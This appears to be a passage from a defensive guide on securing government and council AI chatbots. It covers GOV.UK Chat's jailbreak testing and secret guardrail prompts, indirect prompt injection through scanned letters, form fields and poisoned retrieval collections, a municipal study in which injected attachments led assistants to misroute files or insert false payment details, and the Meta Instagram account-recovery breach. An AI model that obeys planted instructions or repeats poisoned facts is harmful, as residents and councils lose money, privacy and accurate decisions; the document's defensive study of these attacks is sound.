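Refusals are harder to count because GDS gives no false positive rate for the guardrails in its findings from the pilots. The nearest figure is an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. The other 12% could include questions that were wrongly blocked, ambiguously worded or about subjects that GOV.UK covers poorly. GDS improved the rate after the first pilot partly by letting the chatbot ask users what they meant, which is a simple way to avoid refusing people who express themselves unclearly.

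### Public code and private prompts

The UK government's service standard expects teams to make new source code open. In January 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS) decided to publish GOV.UK Chat's code but keep its prompts private, including the instructions for the guardrail calls. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025) gives two reasons. Jailbreak testing had shown that someone with the prompts would have "a significant advantage" in making the system misbehave. The prompts also contain examples of how the chatbot should not behave, some in inflammatory language, which could embarrass GDS. The guardrail settings were still in a private repository as of the April 2026 edition of the developers' guide.

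Security engineers usually distrust such secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A key is short and easy to replace, whereas GOV.UK Chat's private material ran to about 80 kilobytes. Developers can't rewrite that much text after a leak without retesting it all. Users may also extract part of it through conversation, as researchers have done with many other system prompts.

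Kerckhoffs's principle, however, assumes that a defence can be built to survive disclosure, as good ciphers do. Nobody has yet built a prompt-based guardrail that does, so GDS had to choose between publishing imperfect prompts for attackers to study and keeping them private so that attackers would have to probe them from outside. Its guardrail prompts should also be harder to extract than an ordinary system prompt, because the jailbreak check returns a pass or a fail and the answer check returns numbers, so neither produces a reply in which its instructions could appear. Keeping these prompts private seems a sensible way to slow attackers down, provided nobody treats it as the main defence.

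Keeping the prompts secret limits public scrutiny, though. They help determine what a government chatbot will discuss and how it explains policy. One guardrail concerns political rhetoric, but citizens can't see what GDS counts as political rhetoric, and outside researchers can't check the instructions for mistakes. Of GDS's two reasons for secrecy, embarrassment is weaker than security, since most people would understand why a filter for insults contains insults. The security argument is strong for the guardrail prompts but much weaker for instructions about tone, scope and what counts as advice. GDS could publish those instructions, describe the guardrails in ordinary language and show the full text to independent auditors.

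Publishing the code also created work for the developers, who had to rewrite its history to remove references to private material. Keeping two repositories in sync makes the prompts harder to edit and test. A small council might find this extra work harder to manage than GDS does.

A council should give its testers the prompts, whatever it decides to publish. GDS called the advantage of having the prompts significant but gave no measurement of it. Testing with them would show how the service is likely to cope after a leak.

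### Since the launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to all app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by then. At the pilots' rate, about 290 of those questions would have been jailbreak attempts, although GDS did not publish a count. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, so far more people could already try to jailbreak the chatbot than in either pilot.

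The errors that tax specialists reported after the launch did not involve an attack. Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although people lose eligibility above £100,000, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

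The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) found similar problems with everyday questions. The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, when it sometimes does. In another test, LITRG mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked about repaying the winter fuel payment. The answer began with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking total income against the £35,000 threshold. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that a hurried reader would have stopped at the first line. LITRG's accuracy figure for tax was lower than GDS's 90% across all subjects, but it came from a much smaller sample.

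Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction". That claim is easier to defend for jailbreaks than for answers about tax. If 10% of the answers to those first 15,000 questions were inaccurate, users received up to 1,500 inaccurate answers. Most were probably incomplete rather than wrong, because GDS's assessors accept an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. The estimated 290 jailbreak attempts would have produced about two successes at the upper bound of 0.59%, and about 17 even at a success rate of 5.7%. People who jailbreak a chatbot also know they have done so, whereas a parent who gets a wrong answer about childcare may not realise it, and may turn down a pay rise or accept one that costs them money.

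LITRG advises users to take screenshots of their answers. GDS can compare a disputed screenshot with its log for up to 12 months. When planning the first pilot, the developers listed possible liability among the reasons for keeping such data.

In August 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the chatbot experimental. New users see three screens, which explain what it is for, warn that AI can make mistakes and describe what happens to their data. GDS shortened these from a longer introduction and learned that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government, according to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). People who are impressed by a chatbot may be less inclined to check its answers.

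### The website and a chatbot that acts

GDS has long intended to put the chatbot on the GOV.UK website. In March 2026, it planned to start testing approaches later that year. After the May launch, it responded to questions about this by saying only that it would explore the idea in future. Its August update covers only the app, and the roadmap page gives no date for adding the chatbot to the website.

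The delay has a security benefit. App users sign in with One Login, the government's shared login, which for this purpose requires an email address and password but no proof of identity. GDS can therefore group one person's conversations and investigate repeated misuse, even if it doesn't know who the person is. It couldn't do this on a web version without a login, which would also be easier for automated tools to reach. The attempt rate from the pilots could then be badly out of date.

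GDS is also working on a version that carries out tasks for users. It told departments in December 2025 that it was exploring simple transactions, with Ukraine's Diia.AI as an inspiration. Its first AI agent pilot helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers. The government announcement *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes agents that might later update the address on a digital driving licence or register someone with a new doctor, with a possible national rollout from late 2027.

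According to *GOV.UK app* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) was still exploring in July 2026 how agents could help users complete tasks. In the same post, GDS announced a test that would let people view their driver and vehicle records in the app. This would put the records in the same app as the chatbot, though GDS did not announce any connection between them.

GDS plans to give the chatbot "agentic answers" by March 2027. The model will work in repeated steps to produce better answers, using a new architecture that lets GDS add further abilities. In *Actions, skills and modes*, Kowalczyk describes an experiment in which an agent plans its own steps but can use only what designers have given it, such as an action that checks whether a car has passed its annual test. The agent has so far run only in test environments.

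Limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions is a sound start, because it can't misuse an action it doesn't have. But an action that changes an address is far more useful to a fraudster than any answer about bin collections or tax, and none of the 508 attempts could have triggered one. Before GDS connects the chatbot to personal records, it will need new tests in which attackers try to steal or change those records.

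## How can instructions reach the chatbot through documents and web pages?

Users typed the 508 jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat as questions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a document or web page that the chatbot will read, and doesn't need to talk to the chatbot at all. An attacker can also plant a false statement for the chatbot to repeat as fact, which researchers usually call knowledge poisoning. Many safeguards check for instructions, so they don't detect false statements that seem plausible.

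### Four routes into a public service

| Route | Who plants the text | Who is harmed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned or uploaded letter | The letter's author, who may also be the applicant | A visitor who trusts a false summary, or the council and honest applicants | Within a minute at a kiosk; at assessment for an application |
| Public comment or form field | Anyone who can fill in the form | People whose records a staff assistant can read; residents who see the comment in an answer | Whenever the assistant next reads the entry, perhaps months later |
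| Web page in the collection | An outside contributor, an intruder, or an editor by mistake | Everyone who asks about that subject | From the next indexing until someone corrects both page and index |
| Chat transcript | The person chatting | The caseworker, and anyone affected by the decision | When the caseworker reads the summary |

If a resident scans a fraudster's fake council tax letter at the example kiosk, text in the letter could lead the model to present the fraudster's phone number as the council's. On an application portal, the person uploading a document often wrote it and wants the software to favour their application. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) cites a similar case, in which researchers hid prompts in their papers to get favourable reports from AI-powered peer review.

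ForcedLeak, a weakness that Noma Security found in Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce, shows how instructions can reach a model through a form field. An outsider could put instructions in the description box of a web form for sales enquiries, which accepted 42,000 characters and so had room for long instructions. The form saved them in the customer database, and the model read them when an employee asked the AI about that enquiry, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The model could then send customer data to the attacker. ForcedLeak had a severity score of 9.4, and Salesforce has since fixed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A council's "report a problem" form could be attacked in the same way if staff used an AI assistant to read the reports.

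People plant instructions in public text for various reasons, not all of them malicious. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched the public web, including forums and comment sections, for known injection patterns and found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Comments can also distort a chatbot's answer without containing instructions or falsehoods. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) investigates how truthful arguments for only one side shift a chatbot's stance. If a council's chatbot retrieved responses to a planning consultation, an organised group could shift its answers just by taking part in the consultation.

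The transcript route is easy to overlook because the chatbot may have handled the attack well. Even if it declines a visitor's typed instruction, the text stays in the transcript. When the case passes to an officer, a second model reads that text to summarise the conversation, possibly with access to records the chatbot never had. Public reports of this are hard to find. ForcedLeak is the closest parallel, because a stranger's text was also stored until an AI assistant used by staff read it.

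### A test on municipal aid applications

Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, tested the kind of assistant that councils are starting to use to help staff. It reads an application form and its attachments, summarises the file, extracts key data, decides where to send the file, and checks whether the applicant meets the requirements. A case officer makes the final decision. The researchers based the assistant on three real aid schemes from a partner municipality, covering housing for young people, digital tools for small businesses, and social emergencies.

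They ran the assistant on four models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small. The attacks had six aims, listed in the table below, and arrived by five routes: free text, form fields, attachments, table cells, and hidden text or metadata. Each combination came in five styles, such as a plain command or a claim of authority. That made 150 attacks, which the researchers tried on every model under five conditions:

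- no defence;
- datamarking, which inserts markers between the words of untrusted text;
- delimiters around untrusted text, with a rule that the operator's instructions take precedence;
- a simple guardrail that screens untrusted text before the model reads it;
- all three defences combined.

The attacks never changed the official form fields. A successful attack might lead the assistant to report a low income from an attachment, even though the applicant had declared a higher one on the form.

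| Aim of the attack | No defence | Datamarking | Delimiters | Guardrail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Extract internal decision rules | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
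| Get an ineligible applicant recommended | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| All attacks | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

The overall fall from 15.8% to 2.3% comes almost entirely from the top three rows. Each cell covers 100 attempts. With the combined defence, total successes fall from 95 to 14, but those from false summaries and false requirements fall only from 14 to 12. The guardrail can recognise a command to misroute a file because commands don't belong in an application, but a plausible income figure is normal application content.

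None of the defences checks whether a figure in the summary came from the official form or from an attachment, which Cisneros-González and colleagues call a "provenance gap". They offer it as a hypothesis, and they are right to be cautious, because the language model that judged the attacks tended to count too many false summaries as successes and agreed only moderately with human assessors on false requirements.

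Across all conditions, the attack success rate also varied by model, from 1.9% on the most resistant to 15.1% on the least.

Datamarking made the assistant much less accurate on honest applicants' files. Without any defence, the assistant processed 80.5% of these files correctly, getting every criterion and every document right. With datamarking, alone or in the combined defence, that fell to 59%, apparently because the markers made the text harder for the models to read. The guardrail did not measurably reduce accuracy.

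If a council receives 10,000 applications a year and 1% contain an attack, the combined defence would prevent about 13 or 14 successful attacks but add errors to roughly 2,100 honest files. The guardrail alone would prevent about 10 without adding errors. Unless attacks are far more common than 1%, the council should choose the guardrail alone.

Harm was scored from 0 to 4, based on what could happen if the officer acted on the assistant's output. Misrouting, the attack that succeeded most often, averaged 1. Recommending an ineligible applicant averaged 3, and false payment details and leaked decision rules both averaged 4. The researchers conclude that success rates are a poor guide to harm, and that councils should protect payment details and internal rules first.

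I agree about payment details, but the scale partly builds in that result by defining level 4 as fraudulent details or leaked control rules. Leaking the rules seems less serious than sending a grant to a thief, particularly where the eligibility criteria are already public. A score of 1 also seems too low for misrouting when a request for emergency aid ends up in an archive. An applicant would have little reason to misroute their own file, but an ex-partner or landlord who supplied a supporting letter might.

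The test was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often people attempt such attacks on live services or how often the attacks succeed. No case officers took part, and some would have noticed a false income. The researchers gave the models plain text instead of real PDFs or scans, so the test left out text-recognition software, which can lose a hidden instruction or introduce errors. Each attacker got one attempt and couldn't adapt. A council can use the results to compare defences, but not to predict how many incidents it will have.

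### How much text does an attacker have to plant?

Studies of poisoned retrieval collections find higher success rates. *Factual Yet One-Sided* reports that PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack, produced the attacker's answer 90% to 97% of the time by planting five texts per question in a collection of millions. Fewer can be enough, because when *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) also planted five passages per question, at least one passage could produce the attacker's answer alone in 91 of the 92 cases where that answer appeared.

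More recent attacks use only one:

| Study | Planted per question | Attacker's access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 texts | Can put texts into the collection | 90–97% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 document | Can add documents but not change others | 61–91% |
| Korn | 1 document | Can write to the collection, for example by editing a wiki | 24–82% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 text of about 31 words | Can prepare a document that the operator later adds | 86–92% across several models |

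The planted documents in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) present the false answer as a recent correction to established knowledge. The reported success rates probably overstate the danger for a large website. In one of the three datasets, the 100 planted documents shared the collection with only 115 to 127 genuine passages. The dataset with about 9,000 genuine passages had the lowest success rates, at 61% to 63%, though its questions also differed.

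In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) used a more realistic 2.68 million passages and found that the chatbot's design greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. When the software searched once and passed ten passages to the model, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the chatbot otherwise answered correctly. The rate fell to 43.8% when the model could search repeatedly and compare sources, and to 24.4% with a design that worked through thousands of related passages. All three designs used the same model and were about equally accurate without an attack.

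Korn also planted ordinary passages that contradicted the right answer without any persuasive wording, to represent outdated or mistaken entries. The single-search chatbot adopted the wrong answer 30.7% of the time. This is the most relevant figure for a council, since an old fee list that an editor forgot to remove is much more likely than a saboteur. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out the same problem in building regulations, where original and amended editions of the same guidance coexist.

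Some attacks fail because retrieval software usually cuts documents into short chunks, which may split the planted text, and because residents rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that both problems badly weakened earlier attacks. They then trained a small model to write text that works despite both problems, and the attack's success rate fell by only 7% when they reworded the questions.

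The chatbot may also fail to retrieve a planted instruction, because instructions seldom resemble anything a resident would ask. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary planted instructions were never retrieved in response to natural questions in 11 test collections. When the researchers tuned the text to match a chosen question, for as little as $0.21, it was retrieved nearly every time. An amateur's instruction will therefore usually not reach the chatbot, but a competent attacker can get one retrieved cheaply.

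A small collection offers less protection. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) added one rule to a collection of about 60, and about 85% of prompts then retrieved it. A council's few dozen pages on housing are closer in size to that collection than to the millions of passages in Korn's test.

### Could an outsider write to a government collection?

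All these attacks require the attacker to get text into the collection, and the studies generally assume that this is possible. Lu and colleagues state that their study does not cover whether a real service would allow it. If only government editors can publish, an attacker needs an editor's account, a dishonest editor or a fault in the publishing software, and the published success rates apply only after the attacker has used one of these to add text.

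Government websites are often more open than they look. In November 2025 the Kansas Attorney General's site hosted PDFs promoting scams and deepfake software for several days, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025). Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* describes similar files on other official sites. Officials in Washington State blamed tools that let the public upload files, such as a shared calendar. California reported an attack on a document upload portal, and Nevada's transport department pointed to a software supplier.

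The problem extends beyond the United States. UpGuard's *Adult Supervision* used copyright takedown records to find 646 government domains in various countries that spammers had probably used. The Drop Times' *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains* notes that the records don't prove each site was compromised.

The spammers wanted to attract people through search engines, and a chatbot is unlikely to retrieve a PDF about pornography to answer a question about parking permits. But somebody who can upload that PDF can also upload a false page about parking permits. That page can reach the chatbot if the council fills its index with a program that copies everything under its web address, but not if the program copies only the pages on a list from the publishing system.

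So the assumption that only editors can write to the collection is realistic for a council that indexes from such a list and protects its editors' accounts, but not for one that indexes its whole website.

### Controlling what gets in

Under the restriction in the threat table, the kiosk's index contains only pages that staff write or approve, which is the best protection for a document collection. Each page also needs an owner and a review date, and public uploads belong in separate, private storage. Removing superseded pages is as important as preventing outsiders from adding content. When a page changes, the software can show a second editor the old and new versions before the change reaches the chatbot, at least for fees, deadlines, phone numbers and bank details.

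This safeguard fails when an attacker steals an editor's password, or when the second editor approves a change without checking it. Automatic screening is a weak substitute. The paper on construction regulations cites research in which a checking agent reliably blocked planted instructions but struggled with small edits, such as swapping one name for another. Screening could also miss a permit fee changed from £58 to £85, because both amounts look plausible.

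A council can't approve every letter that a visitor scans, so documents need other measures. The easiest is to strip hidden text. *IntraGuard* (2026) explains that PDFs can carry text beyond the visible page or in metadata, and software can remove the simpler forms. A stricter method is to turn each page into an image and run text recognition on it, so the model gets roughly what a person would see. Very small or pale print may still get through, and the image loses the descriptions that some blind users rely on.

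Stripping hidden text and metadata also addresses the smaller part of the problem. In the municipal test, these had the lowest success rate of any route, at 4.7%, compared with 12.5% for visible free text. Attackers don't need to hide their instructions if the officer reads only the summary.

*Marking the origin of text* shows the model which words came from a stranger. Delimiters are easy to add and reduced accuracy on honest files by only 2.5 percentage points in the same test, but they stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The model may still treat a correctly labelled statement as true. Origin marks would be more useful if they stayed attached to each figure in the output, so that an officer could see that an income came from an attachment and not from the form. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

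### Turning a letter into fixed fields

A council can also keep the letter away from the model that can access records. At the example kiosk, one model, with no access to appointments, would read the scan and return three values: the type of letter, chosen from a short list, a reference number and a date. Ordinary code would reject anything in the wrong format. The model that can request appointment lookups would receive only those three values, so the letter's author could not pass it a sentence. The kiosk could then keep lookups available after a scan, instead of disabling them as the threat table specifies. Several other designs also limit what a misdirected model can do.

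The argument for fixed fields is strong, though published tests on public-service documents are hard to find. There are three obvious weaknesses:

- A false value in the right format still passes. If the letter gives the wrong date, so will the field.
- The first model can be talked into choosing the wrong item from the list. Misrouting a file, the most successful attack in the municipal test, was a wrong choice of this sort.
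- Staff will ask for a "notes" field, and a notes field lets sentences through again.

The kiosk also can't use fixed fields alone to explain a letter to the visitor who scanned it. The first model would have to write the explanation, and the kiosk would have to keep that text out of the second model's conversation.

### Human review

A person should approve any output that could move money, refuse aid or close a case. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, also recommends human approval for actions involving sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

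Human review fails if the officer sees only what the assistant wrote, because the attack has already altered the evidence the officer is relying on. An officer with 40 files to clear in a morning is unlikely to open every attachment. Cisneros-González and colleagues note that people under pressure sometimes accept automated advice too readily, although public-sector experiments have had mixed results.

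The screen can make the check easier by showing the declared income from the form next to the income in the summary. Software could compare the two and flag any difference. This would also catch some of the assistant's errors on honest files, roughly one in five of which it got wrong. For a change of bank details, the officer should phone the applicant on a number already on record, never one from the new document.

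A kiosk usually has no official record to check a scanned letter against. It should tell the user that it is summarising the letter's contents and has not confirmed that the council sent it. The council's phone number should come from a fixed reply rather than be generated by the model.

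## What changes when the chatbot can look up or change personal records?

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's chatbot to reset the passwords. Any level 4 public service similarly lets a stranger talk to a language model that can use a function to open or change somebody's record.

### The Instagram thefts

In March 2026, Meta rolled out its AI support assistant, which was meant to solve account problems from start to finish. Meta (2026) listed resetting passwords and changing privacy settings among the actions it could take. Meta had also started offering it to people who couldn't log in. These people can't prove who they are in the usual way, so the assistant had to deal with strangers who merely claimed to own an account.

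Users could ask for a password reset link by email. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug kept the system from properly checking that the address they gave matched the one on the account. Thieves could therefore have the link for someone else's account sent to themselves. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

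The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, more than six weeks later, and put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners.

According to internal documents cited in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), hackers attacked about 34,000 accounts, breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have protected the other 14,000, since the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Victims included the Obama White House's dormant account, a senior US Space Force official and the home security company SimpliSafe.

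Meta disabled the recovery tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also told the attorneys general that it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery routes on its other platforms. Isaac and Tan report that Meta's other AI support products stayed online. Meta had a reason to keep them, since it says its automated agents helped raise the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

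### Prompt injection or a missing check?

The Indian Express (2026) and experts who spoke to Reuters (in Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026) called the thefts prompt injection. Meta says that "the tool itself worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate code path.

On the public evidence, a missing access check describes the Meta failure better than prompt injection does. Meta intended the assistant to arrange password resets for people who asked. The thieves lied about whose account it was, and no software checked. A web form that asked for a username and an email address would also have sent the link to the thief if it had the same bug, and nobody would call that injection.

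The evidence is incomplete, though. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If those instructions limited the model to registered addresses, the thieves also got it to break a rule, and both descriptions are partly right. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers' video showed the assistant adding a new email address to the account and sending a one-time code there, whereas Meta describes a reset link. Meta would also rather blame an ordinary bug than its AI, since it had just begun selling AI agents to other businesses.

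The label is of limited help to an operator choosing a remedy. A classifier that looks for suspicious prompts would probably have let the request through, because it was a polite request for a password reset, which the assistant was meant to handle. Ordinary code that compared two email addresses would have stopped the theft regardless of the model's output. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift made a similar point to Reuters: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

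The chatbot probably still contributed something. Meta's phrase "a separate code path" suggests that Instagram's normal reset route had the check and the assistant's route lacked it. A council could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its booking web page filters appointments so that residents see only their own, but the database behind it will answer any query. A supplier who connects a chatbot directly to that database bypasses the only check. The check belongs in the booking system itself, where every route must pass through it.

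### The confused deputy

The Indian Express also cites a security blog that called Meta's assistant a confused deputy, the term the NCSC's David C applies to language models in general. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

Users of this compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a protected directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

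The compiler failed because it held two kinds of authority, its own and the user's, and couldn't show which it was using for a given file. A language model has the same problem, but unlike the compiler, it can also be persuaded to make requests that it would otherwise decline. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares chatbots with support staff whom callers trick into granting access. Organisations protect staff from such callers with procedures that even a sympathetic clerk can't waive, and a chatbot needs the equivalent.

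At the example kiosk, the lookup program can read all 20,000 appointments because any resident might walk in and ask about theirs. Each visitor has a right to see only their own appointment, and something other than the model has to enforce that limit.

### Who checks, and with whose rights?

The model's requests deserve no more trust than the visitor does. A note from the model that the visitor has proved her identity is not evidence, because she could have manipulated the model into adding it. Before releasing a record, the software therefore needs evidence that didn't come through the model, such as a login, a code that matches the record, or a reply from a phone number already on file.

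Ordinary software outside the model has to check both identity and permission for every request, because the conversation may have changed direction since the last one. If a resident logs in as herself and then asks about someone else's case number, software that checks only her login will hand over the other person's file. The software also has to check whether she may take the requested action on that particular record.

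The request should also carry the user's access rights rather than the service's. When a resident logs in, the login system can issue a token, a temporary pass tied to her account. The chatbot's software sends the token to the records system, which responds as it would if she were using the council's website herself. Even a completely misdirected model can then do only what she could already do. If the chatbot instead uses one master account for everyone, a single bug in its own checks can expose every resident's records.

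Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also recommend giving a booking assistant only the access of the user it is serving. In their example, a user makes a dinner reservation and then asks whether a friend has any bookings that week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. An assistant with only that user's calendar access can't see the friend's bookings. They expect this limit not to make the assistant less useful, which is unusual for a security measure.

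Contact details need extra care because other checks rely on them. Meta's system treated an address supplied in the request as if it belonged to the account's owner. A change of email address, phone number or bank account should require approval through the old contact details, or from a member of staff if the resident has lost access to them.

These checks can't stop a controlling partner who knows the resident's password. They also can't stop indirect injection that misuses the resident's own permissions. If a letter she scans contains an instruction to cancel her appointment and the chatbot follows it, the permission check passes because she is allowed to cancel it.

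A confirmation screen can catch an action the resident didn't intend. Ordinary code should build the screen from the actual request (for example, "Cancel your appointment on 14 May?"), because a misdirected model could describe one action and request another. Confirmation protects honest residents from planted instructions and misunderstandings, but it doesn't stop a dishonest visitor, who will simply confirm the request.

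### Someone else's appointment

A man asks the example kiosk when Maria's appointment is. He says he is her husband and that she has lost the letter. He may be telling the truth, or Maria may have left him and he may want to wait for her outside.

**Free database access.** In the riskiest design, the model writes its own database queries, and its system prompt tells it to discuss only the visitor's own appointments. The model will usually refuse the man, but a reply like "I can't tell you about Maria's appointment" reveals that she has one. If he finds a story that gets past the refusal, he also learns the time, and a more ambitious visitor could get the whole table in a single query. The database may also contain instructions to the model, for example in a notes field that residents fill in when they book. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat databases that others can modify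 as an insecure source.

**A fixed lookup by reference number** only lets the model open a form on the touch screen, not write queries. The visitor enters the code from the confirmation letter, and ordinary software finds the matching record and displays the date, time and desk. The model never sees the code or the appointment, so the man can't persuade it to reveal them, and the company that hosts the model receives no personal data from the lookup. A wrong code always produces the same message, whether or not Maria has an appointment.

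The code has to be long enough to resist guessing. With 20,000 appointments and a random six-digit number, there are a million possible codes, so each guess has a 2% chance of matching *somebody's* appointment. A visitor allowed five guesses would succeed with probability

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%

or about once in ten sessions. Eight characters drawn from 32 letters and digits give 32<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion codes, and the chance per guess falls to about one in 55 million. The letter can print such a code in two groups of four to make it easier to type. Sequential reference numbers, which many booking systems produce, are worse than random ones of any length, because anyone with a letter can guess the next number.

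When a visitor logs in, perhaps by approving the session on their own phone, the software attaches their identity to the session. The function that looks up appointments has no field for a name or number. It returns only the logged-in visitor's appointments, so the model cannot use it to request anyone else's.

| Design | Worst result if the model is fully misdirected | Who can still misuse it | Who has trouble using it |
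|---|---|---|---|
| Free database access | All 20,000 appointments exposed, perhaps altered | Anyone with a persuasive story | Almost nobody |
| Fixed lookup by code | The form opens when nobody wanted it | Someone who has seen the letter | People who have lost the letter |
| Lookup after login | The visitor's own appointment appears unasked | Someone who controls the account, or finds it still logged in | People without an account or a suitable phone; carers |

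If the man still lives at Maria's address, he may have opened her letter. In that case, the fixed lookup will give him the time. Requiring a login protects her better, provided he doesn't know her password, but it also excludes more people, including some who came to the town hall because they find online services difficult. A daughter who manages her father's appointments would need her own login and a record that he has authorised her. Without both, she will use his password.

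For a kiosk that only displays a time and a desk, the fixed lookup seems the better compromise, and residents at risk should be able to have their appointments left out of it. Cancelling or moving an appointment should require a login or a reply from the phone number on file. The man who says his wife has lost her letter can go to the front desk, where a clerk can call Maria at the number on file before telling him anything.

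### Designs that limit what an injection can do

Permission checks settle whose records the system may touch. Other design choices limit what injected text can do with the access that remains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
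|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It chooses the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | Planted text alters the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document is false |
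| Dual LLM | One model can act but never reads outside text; another reads it but can't act | The second model passes on false content |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Planted text alters the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | The user's words still influence what the software looks up |

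The kiosk's lookup form is an action selector. Reducing a scanned letter to a type, a number and a date resembles the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

Most of the six patterns assume that the user is honest and that attacks come through documents, web pages or emails. That assumption suits an assistant that manages its owner's inbox, since the owner gains nothing by attacking it, but someone using a chatbot in a public lobby may be an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest only the action selector and context minimisation for their customer service chatbot, whose users may also be attackers. For untrusted users of the booking assistant, they rely on the calendar's own access rights.

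These patterns make the chatbot less flexible. An action selector can't handle a reasonable request that its designers never thought of. This is a small loss for a council with four or five functions that touch personal records, because the model can still answer general questions freely and send unusual requests to staff.

#### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual LLM pattern furthest. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without ever seeing the data the program will process. A *quarantined* model extracts or summarises untrusted text but has no access to tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against security policies before each tool call. If a planted instruction changes the recipient's address in an email, for instance,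 the interpreter can refuse to send private data to the new address, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program contains one action for "approved" and another for "refused", a false letter can trigger the wrong one, but it can't add a new action to the program.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as keeping "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks and attacks. A newer study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), found a larger loss of performance in systems where one AI agent delegates work to several others. It compared five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest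 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

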